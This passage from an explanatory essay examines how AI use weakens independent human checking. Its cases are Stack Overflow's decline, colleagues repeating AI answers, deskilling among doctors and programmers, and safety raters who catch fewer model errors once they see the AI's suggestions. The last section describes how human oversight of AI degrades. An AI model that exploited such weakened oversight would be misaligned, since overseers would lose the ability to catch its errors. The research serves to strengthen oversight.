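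The programmer didn't have to suspect that the first answer was wrong, and the correction stays on the page for anyone who has the same problem later. In a private chat with an AI assistant, the people who would have objected never see the mistake. Even if the programmer finds and fixes it, the next person to ask gets no warning.

Votes on Stack Overflow are not independent opinions, because voters can see the current score and the other answers. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgements, notes that social influence can amplify errors that people share. Researchers also found that 49% of a sample of 968 posts by new users ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative scores, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

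### How far activity fell

Programmers asked about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 109,120 questions in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. These counts come from the site's public database, which omits deleted questions, and they vary with the date of the query. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 questions and Cornelißen 1,705, a small difference compared with the overall fall.

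Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. It received 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, a decline of about 8% a year. If that rate had continued, people would still have asked about 80,000 questions in September 2026.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives the best estimate of ChatGPT's own effect. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, because early versions were bad at mathematics. If all five sites would otherwise have followed parallel trends, any extra fall on Stack Overflow is the effect of ChatGPT.

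Over the first six months, the number of questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites. The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, though this result is less certain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too.

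The estimate stops at May 2023. By then better models were spreading, including in Russia and China, and were improving at mathematics, so the other sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. There is therefore no equally good estimate of how much of the later collapse AI caused. Some of it may have happened because people have less reason to write answers on a site with fewer readers.

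People who stop posting on Stack Overflow may still read it. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimated that ChatGPT had cut daily visits to the site by about 12% by March 2023. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers. The company stressed this checking of sources when it replied to reports of its death, as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

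Stack Overflow's archive covers recent software less and less well. AI models were also trained on it, so an outdated answer there may both cause an error in a model's answer and mislead the person checking it.

Colleagues may have taken over some of the checking. In the 2026 survey, 72% of respondents said they turn to coworkers for specific answers. A year earlier, 75% told Stack Overflow that they ask another person when they don't trust an AI's output. Checking only in those cases would miss errors in output they trust.

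Reddit, a general discussion site, held up better, at least at first. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in its programming groups and suggested that stronger social ties there protected them. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found much the same for requests for information more generally, ruling out a fall of more than 3.4%. Both results cover only the first months after the launch. On GitHub, where programmers publish code and review each other's work, *Coding Alone?* found that developers' output had become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments, so more code can appear without a matching rise in the number of people discussing it.

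### Which questions disappeared

The decline would matter less if ChatGPT had replaced only duplicates and simple questions that it answers correctly. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign of this in the first six months. By an earlier estimate, duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, too few to explain a 25% fall. The shares of posts with positive, neutral and negative vote totals barely changed, so good posts seem to have declined about as fast as bad ones.

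Experienced users also posted less. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by users with more than 100 earlier posts fell by about 15%, while posts by first-time users fell by only 8%. Burtch and colleagues instead found that newer users were the most likely to leave. They compared Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier rather than with other sites, and nobody has settled which result is right.

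Over a longer period, easy questions clearly declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, a study focused mostly on the programming language Python, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

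If the same shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to roughly 2,000 in December 2025. That is a fall of well over 80%, compared with about 99% for basic questions. But an early study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9% in the months after ChatGPT's launch, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%.

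Han and colleagues also found that the share of easy questions fell most clearly on topics with many older posts, which gave the models plenty to learn from. Programmers therefore seem to have started by taking to AI the questions it was most likely to answer correctly, for which a human check was least useful. But beginners ask many of the easy questions, and Burtch and colleagues point out that beginners may be the least able to recognise an AI's mistakes.

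Votes and difficulty only indirectly measure how often someone corrected a wrong answer. For a more direct measure, researchers could sample questions from before ChatGPT in Stack Overflow's public records, count how often a comment, an edit or a better-rated answer corrected the first answer, and test whether the kinds of questions that were often corrected declined faster than others.

Correcting answers also requires people who know enough to object, and they have been leaving too. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. The study found that contributors with high reputations, which users earn largely through other people's votes, were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. A question that would once have drawn three competing answers may now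 get only one, with nobody to dispute it.

### The ban on AI-written answers

People who stay can also stop being an independent check on AI if they post its answers as their own. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the volunteer moderators who were on Stack Overflow that weekend banned AI-written posts. They called the ban temporary because they felt they had no right to make it permanent, but it was still in place in July 2026. It also covers answers that a person wrote and an AI reworded.

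Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) explains that AI answers were often wrong but looked as if they might be good, and were very easy to produce. People posted thousands of them, many without the knowledge or willingness to check them first. An expert often had to read an answer carefully to see that it was bad. If posting an answer takes one minute and refuting it takes ten, one careless user can keep ten experts busy. The volume of answers overwhelmed the volunteers.

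The concern about accuracy was well founded at the time. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found that more than half of ChatGPT's answers to questions from the site were incorrect. Participants usually preferred the human answers, but they sometimes chose a wrong answer from ChatGPT because it was well written and confidently worded. Voters on the site who made the same mistake would push a wrong answer to the top. Current models are much more accurate, which weakens this reason for the ban.

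Another reason holds however good the models are. The site's help page, quoted in DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, points out that someone who wanted an AI's answer may already have asked for one. If a programmer doubts a chatbot's reply and asks on Stack Overflow, a stranger may paste in the same chatbot's reply under their own name. That stranger is like the guru's follower in Goldman's example, except that the programmer cannot tell that the reply came from the chatbot.

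That disguise also makes the ban hard to enforce. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) describes a detection tool that helped moderators find and remove suspected ChatGPT answers. Meanwhile, Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, has experimented with AI answers of its own.

### When colleagues pass on the AI's answer

Most workplaces have no such ban, and colleagues don't always mention where an answer came from. Suppose a colleague who thinks about a question alone contradicts a wrong AI answer 70% of the time. If half of colleagues pass on the AI's answer instead, a colleague chosen at random contradicts it only 35% of the time. The table shows the effect on a group whose members are otherwise independent.

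| Chance that a wrong AI answer meets an objection from | Everyone thinks alone | Half pass on the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The only colleague asked | 70% | 35% |
| At least one of three colleagues | 97% | 73% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 28% |
| At least five of nine | 90% | 17% |

A user who investigates every objection still has a fairly good check, because one dissenter is enough. The chance that at least one of three colleagues objects to a wrong answer is 1 − 0.3³ = 97% if they all think independently and 1 − 0.65³ = 73% if half repeat the AI's answer. But in the second case all three support the wrong answer 27% of the time instead of 2.7%, or ten times as often.

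A user who goes with the majority does much worse, because each colleague is now more likely to repeat the error than to contradict it. By Condorcet's theorem, consulting more colleagues then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Colleagues may also repeat the AI's answer on the same questions, for instance because those questions look routine. In the extreme case, all three think for themselves half the time and none of them does the other half. The chance that at least one objects is then half of 97%, or about 49%.

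In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, on questions the AI got wrong, doctors were right 52% of the time before seeing its answer and 34% afterwards. If three such doctors made independent errors, the chance that at least one of them was right would fall from 89% to 71%. The true fall may be larger, because the same persuasive answer could mislead all three.

That study did not put doctors into groups, and experiments that give a whole group the same wrong AI answer and count the objections appear to be rare. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) is a closely related experiment on how people's choice of decision aids affects a crowd's accuracy. It starts from the observation that people in the same setting are likely to use the same aids, which can make their errors overlap. To test how AI advice affects objections, researchers could give some groups one model's wrong answer, have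 others work without AI, and record whether anyone objects and whether the group listens.

### Forecasters and models on Metaculus

Researchers can look for this effect in a real community on Metaculus, because the site records how the crowd's forecasts change and those forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Users estimate the probability that something will happen by a certain date. The site combines their estimates into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

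In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro first tested whether different AI models make the same forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated probabilities for 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters.

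The gap between models and people is less certain than these figures suggest, because the range for people comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. This error measure can also produce a high correlation without shared reasoning. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would be off by the same amount in the same direction on every question, so their errors would have a correlation of 1. The 0.77 correlation therefore can't be compared directly with the correlations between right and wrong answers in Kohli's panel of nine models.

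The crowd was much more accurate than the models. Spiro measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The community prediction scored 0.084, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161. Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, so Spiro also removed the 154 questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. The community then scored 0.100 and Claude 0.212. This second comparison probably exaggerates the crowd's lead, because it also removes questions that the models forecast well without having seen the outcomes.

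### Testing whether the models pulled the crowd

Spiro next looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each one, he compared the last community prediction before 1 November 2022 with the first after 1 February 2023. On average, the crowd had moved in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been moving towards the truth, the crowd because news had come in and the models because they were built later. Spiro therefore fitted an equation with a separate term for each kind of pull:

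change in the crowd's forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

Here a is a constant, b measures movement towards what actually happened, and c measures any additional movement towards the models. The estimate for b was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for c was 0.023, with a plausible range of −0.027 to 0.073, so the test detected no additional movement towards the models.

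The statistical power was only 23%, so a study of this size would detect a true pull as large as the estimate less than one time in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give adequate power, but the usual calculation gives about 1,300 for an 80% chance of detecting such a small pull.

Still, the result is evidence against a large pull in this period. If the crowd's forecast was 30% and the models' was 70%, a value of 0.023 for c would move the crowd's forecast by about 0.9 percentage points, and the top of the plausible range would move it by only 2.9.

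The timing is a greater weakness than the sample size. The later community prediction usually dates from soon after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and few forecasters can have been consulting it regularly. Spiro measured how far predictions moved towards the forecasts of models that did not yet exist, assuming that ChatGPT would have given similar forecasts. The test therefore cannot show whether forecasters copy AI models now. Copying by a minority is also hard to detect in a median, and Metaculus attracts skilled forecasters who care about their track records, so people elsewhere may copy more.

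### Biases that people had first

In a third test, Spiro compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of a yes in five subject areas. If forecasters were copying AI, their biases should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT launched. Instead, the correlation between the two sets of biases fell from 0.87 before the launch to −0.28 after it. On technology questions, for example, the crowd overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points before the launch, almost exactly as much as the models did, and underestimated it by 8 points afterwards.

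Spiro concludes that the models inherited biases from human writing, and warns that they could reinforce those biases by confirming them. A correlation across five subject areas is very uncertain, and the later technology figure rests on eight questions, so the change from 0.87 to −0.28 could easily be chance. If the conclusion is right, an AI is a poor check on the mistakes most people make, and a forecaster would do better to look for someone who disagrees with the crowd.

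The accuracy comparison is also out of date, because current models are much stronger than the three that Spiro tested. In Metaculus's tournaments in 2024 and 2025, AI forecasters improved but remained behind the site's elite human forecasters. If models overtake most individual forecasters, each person could improve their score by copying one. But if more than half of them copied the same model, the community prediction would be that model's forecast, and comparing the two would no longer reveal the model's errors.

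## Polish colonoscopy doctors before and after using AI

A colleague who never copies the AI can still fail as a check if they can no longer recognise its mistakes. Deskilling is the loss of a skill from letting a machine do the work. The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. A doctor who gets used to waiting for these marks may overlook growths the software misses.

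Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI, both before and after the centres began using it. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 in a trial that used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The comparison covered about three months before the introduction and about three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived.

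The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors probably missed mostly less advanced growths.

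Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how often doctors caught growths that the AI had missed. But if doctors find a fifth fewer growths of every kind on their own, they will also find a fifth fewer of the growths the AI misses.

### What else changed that winter

All four centres adopted AI within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centre without it. Anything else that changed at the same time could therefore have lowered the detection rate.

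One large change was the workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel would help to test this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

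The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, and patients from a waiting list may differ in ways other than age and sex.

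The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped the most, by about 12 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. About two-thirds of the total shortfall came from the five female doctors. The rate among the 14 men fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance.

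With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the centres had AI, though this difference could be chance. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the AI's marks, they should have done at least as well with those marks as they had before. The lower rate fits a change in patients or workload better than it fits dependence on AI, unless the doctors had begun to search less carefully in every examination.

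### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues argue that unrelated trends are an unlikely explanation because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. But the same reasoning makes a true loss of skill less likely. They suggest that doctors who regularly have AI support may become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to a change of habit. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

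The researchers became more cautious after publication. At first they said that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. In their December 2025 reply to letters, they described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect was genuine. They favour randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work one period with AI and one without, in random order. Some doctors would have AI while others did not, so a busy winter would affect both groups.

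### Follow-up studies in 2026

A Norwegian trial came closest to repeating the study, although it did not randomise the order either. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that requires no laboratory tests.

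| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI period than before it. But the experienced doctors' result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. The experienced doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

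The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

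### Programmers who never gain the skill

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI. A doctor who starts with AI may never learn to find them without it. This is harder to notice than a decline in skill, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. A refresher course would not help either, since it can only restore a skill the doctor once had.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Most had at least four years' coding experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that counts the seconds while other parts of the program run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete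 solution.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. They were also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think people learn this by making errors and fixing them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

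Results varied widely within the AI group. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
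| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who scored well kept trying to understand the code, even when the AI wrote it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table does not show that asking for explanations caused the better scores. More curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. The groups are also tiny. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that later skill was more closely associated with how much people still reasoned for themselves than with how often they asked the AI for help.

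The average difference between programmers with and without AI is better evidence, because Shen and Tamkin randomly chose who got the assistant. But the session lasted about an hour, and they paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it at work.

Experiments on other tasks mostly had similar results. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. After brief help from an AI, people gave up more easily and did worse without it. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews such experiments, also cites one that detected no later loss of skill, and cautions that short experiments do not establish a lasting loss.

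Coding agents now carry out whole tasks by themselves, leaving even less for the user to work out. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people using these agents could finish tasks without understanding the code.

Shen and Tamkin did not include a group that could ask a colleague for help. A beginner might learn no more from a colleague who just hands over working code than from the AI.

### Skills that supervision requires

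Anthropic says its own staff face a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that may fade as they use Claude. One employee worried less about being unable to work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. Another said Claude now leads them straight to the problem, whereas fixing a hard problem by hand used to involve reading a lot of code and documentation that turned out to be irrelevant but helped them understand the whole system.

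A senior engineer mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned to judge by programming without it. More than half of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so most still needed to supervise Claude's output. These are opinions from people who build the product, their answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skills.

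Other employees were not worried. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but said the skills were no longer needed and could come back if necessary. Programmers have given up skills before, such as managing a computer's memory by hand, which most stopped doing when programming languages began to do it for them.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for doctors in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study. They call the change "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. The benefit to patients may also outweigh some loss of unaided skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in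 the US veterans' health system, in which AI raised detection rates whatever the doctor's skill.

People can safely give up a skill if they no longer need it to catch the machine's mistakes. Hardly anyone needs long division to check a calculator. AI still makes mistakes when it writes code, so programmers might stop writing it themselves but would still need to be able to find the errors. But if Shen and Tamkin are right, people learn to find errors partly by writing code and getting it wrong.

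AI can also teach. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school mathematics students with unrestricted AI did better in practice but worse once they had to work alone. A version that guided students through the problems largely removed this harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that learners gained more from a structured setting where they could write, run and correct code than from an ordinary chatbot running on the same model, but the study had no comparison group that learned without AI.

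One senior engineer at Anthropic thought that junior colleagues learned faster by asking Claude. In the Norwegian trial, by contrast, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but almost none of the improvement remained after they stopped, once the results were adjusted for differences between the doctors.

### Keeping checkers competent

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve a problem themselves even when they know Claude could. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice and to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI do not hide a decline. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions and formal skills tests for trainees.

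The Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from unaided practice alone. After the centres adopted AI, doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any practice schedule is likely to require. If AI caused the fall in detection, that amount of unaided work did not prevent it.

Those examinations may have taught doctors little, though, because a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out. Like the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, doctors may need outside feedback to learn from their mistakes. A hospital could run the AI on a recording of an unaided examination and show the doctor what it would have marked. But this would train doctors to find the growths that the AI already finds. To get better at finding the others, they would need feedback from another source, such as a colleague who reviews the recording.

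Software designers are trying to build the practice into the tools. *Agents That Teach* (2026) presents a system that gives programmers short lessons based on what their coding agent is doing, but its creators have not yet tested whether people learn from it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left less of the work to an AI assistant when feedback encouraged them to reflect on their own thinking. The researchers knew of no earlier study that tested whether such designs improve people's later performance without AI.

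To test unaided practice directly, researchers would randomly assign some regular AI users to practice without AI and later count how many of the AI's errors each group caught. No such trial appears to have been published. It would be hard to run, because people do not always stop using AI when asked. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning.

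## Human raters checking AI on safety tasks

AI developers also need people who can spot a model's mistakes. They pay human raters to judge what their models write and do, and use those judgements to train the models and test whether they are safe. As models improve, they may become more accurate than the raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) proposed that developers make complementarity a goal of oversight. Developers would look for ways to combine human and AI judgements that are more accurate than either alone, even when the AI judge is more accurate than people.

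Jain then led a larger study of how much there is to gain from combining human and AI judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gave people and AI models the same 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resembled judgements that human overseers have to make, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive, a plan was safe to carry out, or a statement was true.

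### How often people caught the AI's errors

Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took their most common answer. Two other groups of three answered with AI assistance, each group with a different kind. That makes nine judgements per question, or 35,613 in total, from 416 people.

The unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Per 1,000 questions, the results were:

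| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| **People wrong** | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| **Total** | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

The people correctly answered 127 (37%) of the 347 questions the AI got wrong. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have correctly answered about 217. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either the people or the AI had it would be right on 780 questions.

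People were still a better check than a second model. On the questions set aside for testing, people's errors correlated at 0.41 with a model's, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.60. Gemini was right on about 24% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, well below the two-fifths in the earlier studies of model pairs. People were right on about 37% of them, although they were no more accurate overall than Gemini.

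These were groups of three, however. On the same questions, individual raters were right about 59% of the time and groups about 65%, so a user who asks one person would probably get a weaker check.

The benefit also depended on the task. In one set of questions about whether a household robot should follow an instruction, the human raters rejected 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rejected only two that the raters accepted. On questions about bias and fairness, the raters were right 38% of the time and Sonnet 84%, though the test included only 58 of these questions.

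### The objection that the AI is more accurate

The people were correct 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. A developer who always followed the people instead of the AI would gain 127 correct answers per 1,000 and lose 155, a net loss of 28. The net loss from always following the less accurate source equals the difference in accuracy, however different the two sources' errors are.

A disagreement between people and the AI can be a reason to check an answer more closely, even though it doesn't show who is right. If all the questions were yes/no, people and the AI would disagree on 282 of every 1,000. The AI would be wrong on 127 of those, or 45%, compared with 31% of the questions on which they agreed. When they disagreed, the AI would still be right more often than people.

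In Goldman's terms, the people objected to 37% of the AI's wrong answers and 24% of its right ones. An objection was therefore about 1.5 times as likely when the AI was wrong, which makes it fairly weak evidence of an error. A developer who investigated all 282 disputes would find 127 errors, compared with about 98 in the same number of questions chosen at random. Disagreement is more informative when questions have more than two possible answers.

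A closer look at the disputes could come from an expert, a document or a test. It would be more accurate than relying on the AI alone if it settled more than 55% of the disputes correctly. At 80%, it would fix about 102 of the AI's errors and introduce 31 new ones, raising accuracy from 65.3% to about 72%.

The objection is stronger when the AI is much more accurate than the people checking it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, which implies that the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%. If these had all been yes/no questions, the AI would have been wrong on 24% of the answers people disagreed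 with and 31% of all its answers, so a disagreement would have been a reason to trust the AI slightly more. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the people's disagreements were probably more useful than that, but a checker can be too inaccurate to help.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so an AI's output can also become harder to verify as its accuracy improves. An overseer who has approved 200 correct answers in a row may read the next one less carefully.

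Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) state the objection mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person combines their own information with an AI's recommendation but treats the two as independent even when both rest on the same evidence. For instance, a doctor might count a test result twice, once directly and once through the AI's recommendation. If the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the person it assists.

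Experiments partly support this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI together did better than people alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Margondai and colleagues caution that the results varied widely and that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models.

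Amin and colleagues compare three ways of making a final decision: the person alone, the AI alone, or the person with the AI's advice. They do not consider having someone else investigate when the person and the AI disagree. Their result is therefore a good argument against letting a less accurate person make the final decision, but a weaker argument against asking for that person's opinion.

### Two kinds of AI assistance

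Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI could help people judge better. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and the rater gave the final answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it gave most consistently when asked several times. Raters could change these and had to supply the rest. Gemini then either split up what remained or combined the answers into a final one for the rater to review.

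The table compares people's answers with those that the same model gave on its own, per 1,000 questions:

| | Sonnet: people unaided | Sonnet: people saw its suggestions | Gemini: people unaided | Gemini: people saw its smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, people right | 127 | 71 | 132 | 80 |
| AI right, people wrong | 155 | 108 | 142 | 69 |
| Share of the AI's errors people caught | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
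| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

With either kind of help, people agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The counts imply that the correlation between their errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to 0.62 with the suggestions and 0.68 with the smaller questions. People with help caught about as many of Sonnet's errors as Gemini did.

Overall accuracy does not show this loss. People who used Gemini's smaller questions became slightly more accurate than Gemini, and they were more often right when they disputed one of its answers. But they disputed far fewer answers, so they missed 52 more of its errors per 1,000 questions.

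Sonnet's suggestions sometimes included the right answer, but raters tended to pass over it. On questions about deception where Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and a right one lower, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Raters could not see the ranking, so the reasons given for the wrong answer were presumably more convincing. On one such question, all three raters accepted Sonnet's wrong answer but were less confident in it than the unaided raters were in the right one.

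Gemini's smaller questions often left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. On a question about which of two replies a user had preferred, its filled-in answers pointed to the wrong reply. All three aided raters chose that reply, whereas all three unaided raters had chosen the other. Shi and colleagues observe that the steps looked like deliberation but only repeated the model's judgment.

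Some of the drop may have other causes. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning raters, so the groups may have differed. The assisting models also lacked web search on two factual datasets, while the models whose errors the table counts had it. But the dermatologists who saw CORA's answers showed the same pattern, and Chanda and colleagues compared each doctor's own results across conditions.

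Jain and colleagues found that raters largely avoided the problem when they saw an AI fact-checker's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict. The raters were checking whether sentences written by Gemini were true. On difficult sentences that the fact-checker judged correctly, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those the fact-checker misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did clearly worse on the misjudged sentences than raters with no help.

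Showing people only the evidence means they still have to reach their own conclusion. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this approach on their own tasks. They also suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them the AI's, as some of the studies of doctors did.

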